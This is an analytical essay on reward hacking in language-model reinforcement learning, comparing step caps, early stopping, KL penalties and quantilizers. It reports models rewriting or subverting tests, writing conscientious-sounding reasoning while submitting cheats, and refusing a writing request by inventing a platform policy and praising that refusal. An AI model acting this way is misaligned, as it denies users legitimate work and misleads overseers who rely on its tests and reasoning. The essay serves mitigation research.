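Halfway to onset, the model produces less than one gaming response per step. About 88% of the time passes before the gaming rate reaches 5%, and the rise from 5% to 50% takes only 11 steps. A developer who looked at a few dozen responses at step 60 would probably conclude that nothing was wrong.

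This idealization leaves out at least two important things. Honest solutions also earn reward, so they compete with gaming, and real groups are small. In a group of 16, a single cheating solution gets a push of √15, or about 3.9, while the formula gives 33 at a cheating rate of 0.09%. Real training should therefore start more slowly than the formula implies, which would make the later rise look even more abrupt.

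### How well real runs fit

*Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) allows a rough test. Prime Intellect, a company that sells AI training services, had a one-billion-parameter model write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for using a particular word, a different one in each run. The last column shows what the idealized model predicts when its constant is set to fit the "midnight" run.

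| Secretly rewarded word | Stories containing it before training | Steps until half contained it | Idealized prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 7 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 33 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 41 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 | 57 |

The idealized model predicts the right order and is fairly close for "copper", but it badly underestimates the wait for "Tuesday", which fits the point about small groups. The starting rates are also rough, since they exactly match what 640 sampled stories would give if "Tuesday" had appeared in one of them.

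In the idealized model, making a cheat a hundred times rarer at the start delays its onset only about tenfold, so no starting rate above zero is completely safe. Prime Intellect also concludes that rare exploits are slow to emerge but still possible. An exploit that emerges slowly enough may never matter in practice, however. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two runs in which a grader had a planted bias, such as favouring polite endings, and the model did not exploit it within the standard training time. The researchers think this was because the favoured behaviour was rare, and they expect that the model would learn to exploit the bias with much longer training.

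How quickly a model learns to game its reward also depends on whether it can still gain reward honestly. In another set of Prime Intellect's runs, the model also had to follow explicit writing rules. When it earned credit only for satisfying every rule, which it almost never managed, the secretly rewarded word took over in 38 steps. When it earned partial credit for seven rules and could gradually improve, the takeover took 77 steps. Very easy rules also sped up the takeover, presumably because the model had nothing left to gain from them. So a step cap that is safe on moderately difficult problems could be too high for harder ones.

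*Investigating reward hacking*, by the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, provides a counterexample to the LeetCode result in the same family of models. EleutherAI trained larger Qwen 3 models on about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, and the models learned to game very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models looked more susceptible. After training on examples of some exploits, they used new ones in about 25% of cases without being told to, compared with under 5% for Qwen.

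But the GPT-OSS models resisted gaming in experiments at the UK AI Security Institute. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained four models on invented documents describing three exploits, then rewarded them for passing tests that had those weaknesses. Both Olmo models learned to game the tests, but neither GPT-OSS model did. In a different set-up, where the prompt described the exploits and asked the model not to use them, one Olmo run learned to game and later stopped. A developer therefore can't determine the right step cap from the model's name.

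### A few cheats among the examples

Before reinforcement learning, developers often train a model to imitate worked examples from a stronger model. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) found that a few cheats among those examples can determine whether the later training goes wrong.

Khalifa and colleagues use a task from the number game Countdown, in which the model must combine a given set of numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. The model receives one file with the problem and another with the test, and it can edit both. The reward depends on whether the test passes, but they separately check whether the answer solves the original problem.

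Without worked examples, only two of eight models learned to game the reward, and the other six got better at the arithmetic. One of the two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, couldn't make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10 as asked, so it changed the target to 175 and wrote 96 + 83 + 6 − 10. People do something similar when they answer an easier question than the one they were asked.

Khalifa and colleagues then trained the models that had not gamed the test on about 15,600 worked examples from OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. They had kept every example that passed the test, including about 1.2% that passed by cheating. The models still almost never gamed the test at the start of reinforcement learning, but several began to do so within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B reached gaming rates of 80–90% during training, while two smaller models stayed below 20%. Llama-3.1-8B was the only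 larger model whose rate stayed close to zero.

In a further experiment with three small models and 2,000 examples per run, gaming started later when 5% of the examples were cheats than when 10% or 20% were. The examples also influenced the method of gaming. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the test file, as o4-mini had sometimes done, and never changed the target when it gave its most probable answer.

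A gaming rate near zero before reinforcement learning is therefore weak evidence that a given step cap is safe. Developers also need to know what was in the earlier training. In this case, removing the cheats from the worked examples was a better option than a cap. When Khalifa and colleagues did this, gaming stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of the problems, the best result of any method they tried.

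### Forecasting onset for a step cap

*SimHack* is the largest attempt to predict when gaming will take over. Its runs used Wong and colleagues' test-overwriting loophole and a second one, which rewarded programs that worked only on the examples in the prompt. The onset of gaming came at different steps in repeated runs of the same recipe, as one would expect if the timing of the first few gaming responses is random.

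The researchers built a simulator that replaces the model's billions of internal numbers with three probabilities for each problem: that the model solves it, that it games the test, and that it does something else. The simulator draws simulated responses from these probabilities, then updates the probabilities as training would. Rewarding a cheat on one problem can also raise the probability of cheating on others, and the simulator estimates the size of these effects from real runs.

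They fitted the simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters and used it to predict onset for Qwen3-4B under eight recipes. The predicted median onset was wrong by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for forecasts based on five real runs of the same recipe. These averages slightly understate the errors, because both methods have an error of exactly zero on one recipe, probably because its runs never reached onset and all received the final step as their value. Without that recipe, the errors are about 12.9% and 26.9%.

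Even with a forecast error of only 11%, a safe cap has to come well before the predicted onset. Suppose the forecast is step 100 and the true median onset is step 90. In the idealized run above, gaming reaches 5% by step 79, so a developer who wanted to stay below 5% would have to stop about a fifth earlier than the forecast. Even that protects only a typical run, since half of all runs reach onset before the median. The simulator can also predict the step by which a fifth of runs will reach onset, but a cap at that step would still be too late for one run in five.

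The ten small runs used for the forecast took fairly little compute, about 133 GPU-hours, compared with about 49 for a single run of Qwen3-4B. But the researchers also sampled 1,024 responses to each of 992 problems from the untrained model. That is about a million responses, roughly as many as 20 full training runs produce, although generating responses takes less compute than training on them.

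Forecasts can also help developers postpone gaming. The researchers used the simulator to choose four new orderings of the training problems. In real runs, gaming began 96.6% later on average than with four more ordinary orderings, so the model could train for almost twice as long before it started. Starting with easy problems, which is common practice, made gaming begin sooner, possibly because the hard problems then came together at the end, when few honest solutions were left to compete with cheats. The same number of steps can therefore put very different amounts of pressure on a model to game its reward.

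These forecasts have a serious weakness because they depend on earlier runs in which researchers already knew the exploit and could detect it. Nobody can forecast an unknown exploit this way, and developers who know about one can often repair the tests instead. *SimHack* argues that repairing every weakness becomes harder as training environments grow more complex. That is reasonable, but it means a forecast-based cap is useful only for loopholes that developers know about and can't easily close. Results from a model with 4 billion parameters also may not hold for the leading commercial models, which are much larger.

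### What early stopping has to watch

Early stopping needs no forecast, but it does need a check on true quality. In some experiments, such a check would have made it possible to stop training near the model's best point. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a model trained to answer medical questions, with a grader scoring its answers against a checklist. The model's score on a separate set of difficult health questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising until training ended at step 600. In a similar run on science questions, the separate score fell 22 points from its peak.

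The check only has to cover a sample of responses, so it can be useful even if checking every response is impractical. If 5% of responses game the reward, someone who carefully checks 60 of them has about a 95% chance of finding at least one cheat. If 1% do, the same chance requires checking about 300. In the idealized run, the smaller sample would reliably give warning about 11 steps before onset, and the larger one about 27 steps before. Chicago's retests likewise covered only some classrooms.

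A check fails if it has the same weakness as the reward. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that coding agents copied existing fixes, for example from the project's version history, both during training and on two evaluation benchmarks. The researchers noticed and removed this material, but a developer who relied on those benchmark scores could have seen them rise and continued training. Early stopping doesn't protect against gaming that nobody detects, because the developer has no reason to stop.

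Using a good check only to decide when to stop training puts far less optimization pressure on it than adding it to the reward. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) found that when training penalized only detectable gaming, models shifted to a high rate of undetectable gaming.

Gaming can also decline before it becomes dominant. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) gave two small models permission to rewrite the tests for LeetCode problems. Both often tried to rewrite them from the first step, but they wrote tests that their own solutions failed. From about step 10 to step 25, they mostly went back to attempting the problems, but solved few. They then returned to rewriting the tests, this time with functions that printed values and checked nothing. The same pattern appeared in all five repeats with each model. Someone who checked at step 20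 might well have concluded that the models had stopped cheating.

The lull in gaming ended because honest work earned too little reward. On easier problems, one of the two models never went back to gaming. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct answers could count towards each update, the lull became shorter.

### Warning signs before the gaming starts

Developers could stop training before gaming became common if they could see it coming. In *reward hacking indicators*, EleutherAI researchers tried to estimate how likely a model was to use an exploit while the exploit was still very rare. They gave the model the opening words of reasoning that led towards the exploit, let it continue, and corrected for how unlikely it was to produce that opening by itself. At the early checkpoints, the estimates were too low by factors of roughly 350 to 100,000.

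The trend in the estimates did predict which exploits would become common, but EleutherAI considers this test too easy. It mostly involved distinguishing a model that was training on examples of exploits from models that were not, and it did not use reinforcement learning. The reason for the low estimates may matter more. At one early checkpoint, 62.5% of the exploits looked accidental, because the reasoning that came with them contained no words such as "cheat" or "bypass". A monitor that searches a model's reasoning for signs of intent could miss the responses that training is beginning to reinforce.

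Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, had more success by questioning the model directly. They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on tests with three known weaknesses. At regular intervals, they showed it a fixed set of cheating solutions and asked whether each one solved the task, whether the tests would accept it, and what made that possible. Two other models rated the answers from 0 to 5. The warning score was the share of solutions for which all three answers got at least a 4.

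The score passed 35% near step 124, about 40 steps before sustained gaming (a rate of at least 25% at two evaluations in a row) began near step 164. The score also helped predict later gaming beyond what the current gaming rate could. Among checkpoints where less than 5% of responses gamed the tests, the gaming rate twenty steps later was 5% for those with a low score and 37% for those with a high score.

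Beigi and colleagues call the 35% threshold descriptive, so it may need adjusting for a new run. The method also requires examples of cheating solutions, so someone must already know the exploits. A direct check on quality might have given an earlier warning, since the share of solutions that passed the full tests peaked at 49% near step 100, well before the warning score reached its threshold, and eventually fell to 12%. The warning score would be most useful where developers know the likely exploits but can't measure true quality often.

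A model that stops training at step 124 would game fairly rarely, but it could already recognize many cheats that the tests would accept. Most teachers also know how they could alter an answer sheet, so this knowledge is not very alarming by itself. It matters more if training resumes. Beigi and colleagues trained a model that was already gaming for 80 steps on the true reward, and its gaming rate fell to 3%. When they restored the flawed tests, the rate returned to 25% within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. A cap that was safe for the original model would be much too long for one that has learned to game before, even if it has since stopped.

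## KL penalties: models trained against learned judges and test suites

Step caps and early stopping work best when developers already know which exploits to look for. A KL penalty does not require that knowledge, because from the first update it penalizes every departure from the reference model, whether or not the departure involves gaming.

### The objective and its solution

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the usual objective. Training looks for the model π with the highest value of

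average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the reference model and β is the penalty weight, the price of one nat of divergence. The KL divergence here is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the responses y that the trained model writes.

The best model under this objective has an exact formula:

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here r(y) is the reward for response y, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best model, solve the formula for r(y) and put the result into the objective. After some cancelling, the objective becomes

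β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is smallest when π and π\* are identical.

So the solution is the reference model with each response's probability reweighted by exp(reward/β). If one response scores a point more than another, its odds against the other grow by a factor of 2.7 when β is 1, 55 when β is 0.25, and 22,000 when β is 0.1. Suppose a coding model games its tests in 0.09% of responses before training, like the one in the LeetCode experiments, and that gaming gets a reward of 1 and everything else gets 0. The solution then games the tests in 0.24% of responses at β = 1, 4.7% at β = 0.25, and 95% at β = 0.1.

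Gaming is much less common when the model can also solve the problem honestly. The formula multiplies the probabilities of two responses with the same reward by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. If the model could already solve a problem honestly 20% of the time, then under the formula the trained model would game it in only about 0.4% of responses, even at β = 0.1. If it could solve the problem one time in 10,000, the figure would be 86%. A KL penalty therefore gives the least protection on problems that are too hard for the model. Real training only approximates the formula, since it can reinforce only the responses it samples.

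The effect of the weight β also depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Some training recipes rescale rewards during training, so a weight of 0.01 may be much stricter in one experiment than in another.

### How much gaming a KL budget allows

It's easier to reason about the divergence itself than about β. Suppose a developer sets a KL budget, a maximum divergence from the reference model. If the gaming rate was p₀ before training and is p afterwards, the divergence must be at least

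p log(p/p₀) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))

This is the KL divergence when there are only two outcomes, gaming and not gaming. Sorting responses into two groups discards detail, which can only lower the divergence, so the true figure is at least this large. Working backwards from a budget gives a ceiling on the gaming rate. For a starting rate of 0.09%, the ceilings are:

| KL budget (nats) | Highest possible gaming rate |
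| --- | --- |
| 0.15 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 12% |
| 1 | 22% |
| 2 | 38% |
| 5 | 79% |
| 7 | 100% |

A KL budget has to be very small to keep gaming rare, and above about 7 nats it guarantees no limit on gaming. Even if the model had started out gaming a hundred times less often, keeping gaming to at most 5% would require a budget of no more than about 0.38 nats.

These are worst cases, in which all the allowed divergence comes from gaming. Training comes close to the worst case when gaming earns the most reward, because the solution then multiplies the probability of every gaming response by the same factor and keeps the other responses in the same proportions to each other. More often, much of the divergence comes from other changes, such as format, style and real improvement. A model can be 50 nats from its reference and game very little, but then something other than the KL limit is keeping the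 gaming rate low.

### True quality at increasing distance

In their 2022 experiments, Gao and colleagues used models from OpenAI's GPT-3 series. The gold reward model, which stood in for people, had 6 billion parameters, and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed a simple curve as KL divergence grew:

gold score = d × (a − b log d), where d = √KL

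The constant *a* describes how quickly true quality improves at first, and *b* how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). If *a* were three times *b*, true quality would peak about 55 nats from the starting model. Larger proxy reward models had nearly the same *a* but a smaller *b*, so they allowed more optimization before true quality fell. The size of the model being trained mattered less, since models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence.

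The KL penalty resembled early stopping in these experiments because the gold score still depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point. A heavier penalty made the model settle at a shorter distance, but it didn't improve the gold score at any given distance. It did raise the proxy score at a given distance, which widened the gap between the two scores.

On this evidence, a KL penalty lets the developer choose a stopping point without watching for it. To choose β well, the developer still needs some knowledge of where true quality peaks. Some later experiments have had different results.

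### Learned judges in 2026

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated this kind of test with newer models. They used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge, which scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained a smaller judge, with 14 billion parameters, to predict those scores without reasoning first, and then trained Llama-3.1-8B to get high scores from the smaller judge. They ran this last step without a KL penalty and with penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The model gamed the judge in a similar way at every weight.

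The formula for the solution may explain why. Liu and colleagues used GRPO, whose rescaled rewards for a good and a bad response typically differ by about two units. At a penalty weight of 0.1, a lasting difference of two units would multiply the odds in favour of the higher-scoring response by exp(20), or nearly 500 million. This is a rough estimate, since the rescaling changes during training, but it suggests that even the largest penalty they tried was far too small to restrain an exploit that the judge scored highly.

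Judges that reasoned before scoring led to stranger results. Llama-3.1-8B, this time trained without a KL penalty, learned to refuse requests by inventing rules against them. When a user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful, the model replied that platform policy forbade writing text, added a line marking the end of its response, praised its own refusal, and then wrote out the imaginary policy. The gold judge gave this kind of answer high scores, even when its instructions warned about the trick. A developer relying on the gold judge would therefore have seen no reason to stop training. People also cite nonexistent rules to avoid work, but few employees would add praise for their own refusal and have an evaluator accept it.

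Ono and colleagues tested KL penalty weights of 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01 on a one-billion-parameter model that summarized Reddit posts. At 0.001, true quality collapsed. At 0.01, it peaked about 100 nats from the reference model and then declined. By the end of training, the gold reward model scored the trained model's summaries above human-written ones 21% of the time, compared with 16% before reward training. As the model moved away from its reference, the proxy reward model's accuracy on its responses fell towards 50%, no better than guessing. This is the main argument for penalizing distance from the reference, since a reward model is trained on responses near it and is unreliable on others.

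Their own remedy targets cases where the proxy reward model wrongly scores a response above or below the average of its group, because training on such an error makes a bad response more likely. For each response, the training program calculates how much the reward model's final layer would have to change to move the score to the other side of the average, and gives less weight to responses for which a small change would be enough. Combined with a KL weight of 0.01, this raised the final win rate from 21% to 60%. The KL penalty was still needed, because at a weight of 0.001 true quality collapsed with or without the remedy.

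The comparison probably makes the KL penalty look worse than it is. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a model of the same size and family reached 62% on the same task, judged by the same gold reward model, with a carefully tuned, ordinary KL penalty. The two studies may have differed in their proxy reward models or training length. Still, a 40-point difference between two versions of the same method shows how much the results depend on the settings. Both studies also used the true measure of quality to choose those settings, which developers outside a laboratory often can't do.

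### Gradient regularization and moving the reference

That second study proposes replacing the KL penalty with gradient regularization. Its premise is that a trustworthy reward changes gradually between similar responses, while an exploit is often a narrow spike, such as a jump in score caused by odd formatting. Training therefore penalizes how steeply the reward changes with the model's parameters, which favours broad regions of high reward over spikes. The method doesn't limit how far the model can move from its reference.

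The researchers tested this on school maths problems with two kinds of reward. One was an exact check of the answer, plus some credit for format. The other came from a small AI judge that was given the correct answer, though models learned to fool it with extra brackets and made-up HTML tags. The researchers also tested general instructions from the AlpacaFarm collection. The maths rows show the share of problems solved correctly, and the last row shows how often a separate judge preferred the model's answer to a reference answer.

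| Task and reward | Model size (parameters) | No restraint | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maths, AI judge | 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Maths, AI judge | 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Maths, exact check | 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Maths, exact check | 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Instructions, reward model | 3 billion | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |

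The second row is the best evidence here in favour of KL penalties. The larger maths model could solve 37.5% of the problems before training. Training against the judge without a penalty nearly destroyed that ability, while training with one improved it. With the exact check, which was much harder to fool, the smaller model scored about 8 points lower with the penalty than without it. A KL penalty is worth using only when the reward is easy to game, and developers often don't know whether it is.

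The same study also tried resets, in which the current model periodically becomes the new reference model and the penalty starts again from zero. On the Reddit summaries, resets raised the win rate of the one-billion-parameter model from 62% to 78% and also helped two of the other three models. On AlpacaFarm, though, they did slightly worse than a fixed penalty for two of three model sizes.

In theory, resets should have the same effect as a lighter penalty. Each reset multiplies the probabilities by exp(reward/β) again, so the ideal solution after *i* rounds is the same as with a penalty weight of β/*i*. But in practice, the researchers found that no lighter fixed weight matched the resets. They think the benefit comes from long training between resets, which lets the model settle in flatter regions.

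Resetting the reference model is a bad idea for a developer who wants a firm limit on gaming, because gaming learned before a reset no longer adds to the KL penalty. With a budget of 0.15 nats between resets and a starting rate of 0.09%, gaming could reach about 5% by the first reset, 20% by the second and 45% by the third. Gaming can grow in organizations in the same way when each year's managers treat last year's shortcuts as normal.

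### Coding tests and what the model writes beforehand

Golechha and colleagues tested KL penalties on coding models whose prompts described three ways to cheat and told them not to use any. The cheats were redefining equality so that every comparison came out true, exiting the program before the tests could fail, and altering the test report. The researchers trained each of four models with penalty weights of 0, 0.005 and 0.02, and every model learned to game the tests at most of these weights. In a further sweep on one model, with weights up to 0.1, lighter penalties led to faster gaming.

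The problems were very hard because the researchers had removed those that a much stronger model could solve in one attempt. The formula predicts that a KL penalty will have the least effect on such problems.

Golechha and colleagues also checked whether the models' written reasoning matched their actions. In both of the Olmo models they examined, a KL penalty with a weight of 0.02 led to less faithful reasoning than no penalty. The models wrote about trying to solve the problem properly and then submitted a cheat. For the smaller Olmo model, the gaming rates with and without the penalty were similar, so the main effect was to make the gaming harder to see. When Golechha and colleagues reported these comparisons in March 2026, they had not repeated them with different random seeds.

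A likely explanation is that the penalty covers everything the model writes. The total divergence is the divergence of the reasoning plus that of the answer given the reasoning. The reference model's reasoning on a coding problem is nearly always about solving it, so reasoning openly about a cheat incurs a large penalty, and no reward is given for describing the cheat honestly. If the model can cheat without thinking it through in writing, it can pass the tests with the smallest penalty by leaving its reasoning as it was and changing only the final code.

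This is a serious problem for anyone applying process accountability to such a model. An evaluator who reads the reasoning would see the kind of conscientious work the reference model did, much as an inspector might see exemplary lesson plans from a teacher who alters answer sheets in the evening. A person usually has to plan this kind of deception, but a model under a KL penalty may produce it simply because text that resembles the reference model's incurs little penalty. The developer might see a lower gaming rate and reassuring reasoning, and conclude that the limit was working.

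Open reasoning about cheating doesn't show that a model has good character either. Golechha and colleagues found that the model trained without a penalty, which wrote openly about its cheats, misbehaved more on unrelated tests, for example by framing a colleague. But a developer can at least find a cheat that the model describes.

### Distance without direction

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that a KL penalty can't guarantee less gaming without also risking honest work. RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, trains models on rewards from automatic checks such as tests.

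A test suite may accept two kinds of answer, A and B, one correct and the other a cheat. The training program's records, including the rewards, the responses and the distance from the reference model, would be the same whichever kind was the cheat, so a penalty calculated from them must push the model in the same direction in both cases. If the penalty makes B less common, it reduces cheating in one case and correct answers in the other. Collecting more results from the same tests doesn't help, because they accept both.

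Moya and colleagues rule out only a guarantee that holds in every case. A penalty can still work well when the reference model is mostly honest, because staying close to it favours honest answers. But if training has already made a model more honest than its reference, pulling it back towards the reference makes it less honest.

Gao and colleagues had pointed out the same weakness less formally. Some changes to a model increase KL a lot without affecting either the proxy or the true reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour substantially while adding little KL. They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-*n* to reach similar results, so a given number of nats means different amounts of optimization under the two methods.

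One response is to limit the direction in which training moves a model instead of the distance. Deng, Huang and colleagues tested this in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026). They first trained a three-billion-parameter model briefly on clean maths examples and recorded the main directions in which its parameters moved. They then ran reinforcement learning on prompts that contained a loophole, and removed any part of each update that pointed outside those directions. Without this restriction, and with a KL weight of 0.001, the proxy reward reached about 0.9 within 50 steps, and true performance fell from a peak of 0.51 to zero by the end of the second pass through the data. Gradient regularization delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. When updates were restricted to five of the recorded directions, true performance was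 still 0.53 at the end of the second pass.

Deng and colleagues call this study preliminary, and its KL penalty of 0.001 is too light for us to learn much about KL penalties in general. The result does count against relying on gradient regularization alone. A loophole that works on every problem may be a broad region of high reward rather than a narrow spike, and gradient regularization does not penalize broad regions. The clean examples also matter, because they add information about correct work that the flawed reward lacks.

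Moya and colleagues add such information through audits, in which someone checks whether accepted responses are correct. Their small language model had to replace digits according to a rule, but the automatic check looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that made cheating easy. After ordinary training, the check accepted 99.4% of responses, but only 2.2% were correct. When audits of a quarter of the accepted responses guided the updates, 95.2% were correct. Auditing all of them raised this only to 97.2%. The task was very simple, and the audits were always right, whereas most auditors sometimes make mistakes.

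### Extreme errors and imperfect imitators

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, identify another limit, which depends on how large a reward's errors can get. An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as the error gets larger. Suppose one response in a billion mistakenly receives a reward of a million points. Raising its frequency to one in a thousand adds 1,000 points to the average reward but only about 0.013 nats of KL divergence. The other 99.9% of responses stay the same, so the model scores much higher without being more useful.

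If the errors are heavy-tailed, there is always a rarer response with a bigger error, and the penalized objective has no best solution at any β because Z is infinite. If the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true quality, loosening the penalty keeps raising true quality. Kwa and colleagues examined some existing reward models and found them consistent with light tails. Rewards with a fixed maximum, such as a passed test or a score out of nine, can't have heavy tails. Heavy tails are therefore a concern for open-ended rewards, such as profit.

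In the example, only one response in a thousand is a cheat. The KL budget still limits how often the model games its reward, but it doesn't ensure that a higher reward reflects better work or that the rare cheats are harmless.

*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model kept close to a reference model that imitates people may still behave in ways no person would. The imitator has to predict what people would do in situations it has never seen, and a sensible predictor that is unsure will give some probability to many simple behaviours, including ones that no person would choose.

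Suppose a careful bookkeeper would never delete a ledger, but the imitator, faced with an unfamiliar accounting system, gives deletion a probability of one in a thousand. A model that always deletes the ledger in that situation has a KL divergence of only log(1,000), or about 6.9 nats, from the imitator, although its divergence from the bookkeeper would be infinite. A capable model could therefore steer towards unfamiliar situations, where unusual behaviour adds little to the KL penalty. Cohen and colleagues think that the systems of 2024 were too weak to show exactly this failure, although they found some signs of it when they trained a language model. They propose, at least in theory, using a more cautious imitator as the reference, one that asks for help when it is unsure what a person would do.

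### What a tight budget can do

A tight enough KL budget still limits gaming despite these arguments. The two-outcome formula holds for any kind of gaming, including exploits that nobody has noticed, however large the errors in the reward are. Moya and colleagues accept this point and show that the gaming rate can't change by more than √(KL/2), so gaming stays rare if it was rare in the reference model and the KL divergence is small. Their bound is simpler than the two-outcome formula but much looser. For a divergence of 0.15 nats, it allows a rise of 27 percentage points, while the formula allows a rise of about 5 points from a starting rate of 0.09%.

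A budget requires only an estimate of the reference model's total gaming rate, whereas a step cap requires a forecast for each exploit. If careful reviewers check 3,000 of the reference model's responses and find no cheats, they can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. The responses have to come from the situations that the trained model will face. The argument of Cohen and colleagues still applies here, because a starting rate measured on familiar accounting systems is weak evidence of the rate on unfamiliar ones.

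The budget also limits only the average over all prompts, so gaming can concentrate on the hardest ones. A developer who allows 0.15 nats on average could end up with 1.5 nats on a tenth of the prompts and none on the rest. The ceiling would then be about 30% on that tenth, though the overall rate stayed near 3%. Chicago's cheating was similarly concentrated in low-achieving classrooms.

A tight budget may also help by keeping bizarre exploits rare. Suppose the reference model would produce one such exploit once in half a billion responses. A budget of 0.15 nats could raise its rate to only about 1%, compared with 5% for a trick that starts at 0.09%. Since the reference model learned mostly from human writing, the exploits it produces more often are more likely to be ones that people know about.

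To get these guarantees, a developer has to enforce the divergence budget directly. The sweeps of 2026 fixed the weight β and let the divergence vary. Under the bound that Moya and colleagues derive, the divergence for rewards of 0 or 1 can be as high as 1/β. A weight of 0.1 therefore guarantees only that the divergence stays below 10 nats, by which point the ceiling on gaming has disappeared. Guaranteeing 0.15 nats this way would require a β of more than 6. A developer could instead measure the divergence during training and, when it reaches the limit, raise the weight or stop.

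It is hard to do useful training within 0.15 nats. It is possible in principle, since a model can go from solving 20% of problems to solving 40% by moving only about 0.10 nats, but real training moves models much further. The summarizing model that Ono and colleagues trained with a weight of 0.01 was about 100 nats from its reference when its true quality peaked, more than 600 times the limit for a 5% ceiling. Divergence can build up even more over long chains of reasoning.

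## Quantilizers and best-of-n sampling: a cap on how far any behaviour is amplified

A quantilizer limits how far each behaviour can be amplified, whereas a KL budget limits an average, so training can use all of it on one exploit. Jessica Taylor's design keeps the top-scoring fraction *q* of a trusted distribution, such as the responses a model gives before reward training. It then picks one of those responses at random, with the same relative probabilities as in the trusted distribution.

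### The bound and its proof

Let D(a) be the probability of response *a* under the trusted distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The responses that survive the cut had a total probability of *q*, so dividing by *q* makes their probabilities add up to 1 again:

Q(a) = D(a)/q for responses in the top fraction, and 0 for the rest

A response on the boundary may get something in between. In every case Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q, so no response becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was. If response *a* does harm c(a), which is zero or more, then

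expected harm = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) c(a)

Expected harm therefore rises by a factor of at most 1/*q*. If each gaming response counts as a harm of 1 and every other response as 0, expected harm is the gaming rate, so the same limit applies to it. The limit holds even if one cheat can be worded in a thousand ways, because it applies to the combined probability of all the wordings.

The proof works even if nobody knows what the harms are. MIRI gives the example of a stock-trading program that maximizes profit, ignoring whether its trades crash the market. A program that picked from the most profitable 10% of what human traders do could cause at most ten times the traders' expected damage, even if its designers had never thought about crashes.

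Taylor also showed that no other rule with this guarantee gets a higher average score. The guarantee has to cover every possible harm, including one that only response *a* causes, so a rule that meets it can't choose *a* with probability above D(a)/q. A quantilizer gets the highest average score within that limit by giving each response its maximum probability, starting with the top-scoring one, until the total reaches 1.

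Every program that passes a set of coding tests gets the same score, so a quantilizer needs a way to handle ties. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines one that shares probability among tied responses in proportion to how common they were, whereas earlier definitions broke ties arbitrarily. Suppose a model solves a problem honestly 20% of the time and games the tests 0.09% of the time, and *q* is 1.8%. With proportional sharing, about 0.45% of the programs picked game the tests. If a developer broke ties in favour of shorter programs, and the programs that gamed the tests were shorter, the figure could be 5%.

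### The same ceiling with a cap and with a KL budget

Before training, Qwen3-4B gamed its LeetCode tests 0.09% of the time. To keep gaming at or below 5%, 1/*q* can't exceed 5/0.09, so *q* must be at least 1.8%.

A quantilizer with a *q* of 1.8% can have a KL divergence of up to log(1/q), or about 4.0 nats, from the reference model. A KL budget of 4.0 nats alone would allow a gaming rate of 66%, according to the two-outcome formula for KL ceilings. The KL budget is so much looser than the quantilizer's limit because KL divergence averages the logarithm of each response's amplification. Each time the model gives a response, having made it a thousand times as likely adds only three times as much to the divergence as having made it ten times as likely. The quantilizer allows the tenfold increase but not the thousandfold one.

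The difference is greatest for the rarest behaviours. A KL budget of 0.15 nats could let the exploit rise from one in half a billion responses to about 1%, but under the quantilizer it could reach only about one in nine million. The same cap would let the one-in-a-billion, million-point error from *Catastrophic Goodhart* add less than 0.06 points to the average score, so exploiting it would gain little.

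The cap also holds for each prompt separately, while a KL budget usually limits an average over prompts. However, gaming can still become frequent on some prompts if the reference model's gaming is uneven. If all the gaming behind its 0.09% overall rate came from a tenth of the prompts, its rate on those would be 0.9%, and a quantilizer could raise that to 50%, though the overall rate would still be at most 5%.

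### Best-of-n as an approximate quantilizer

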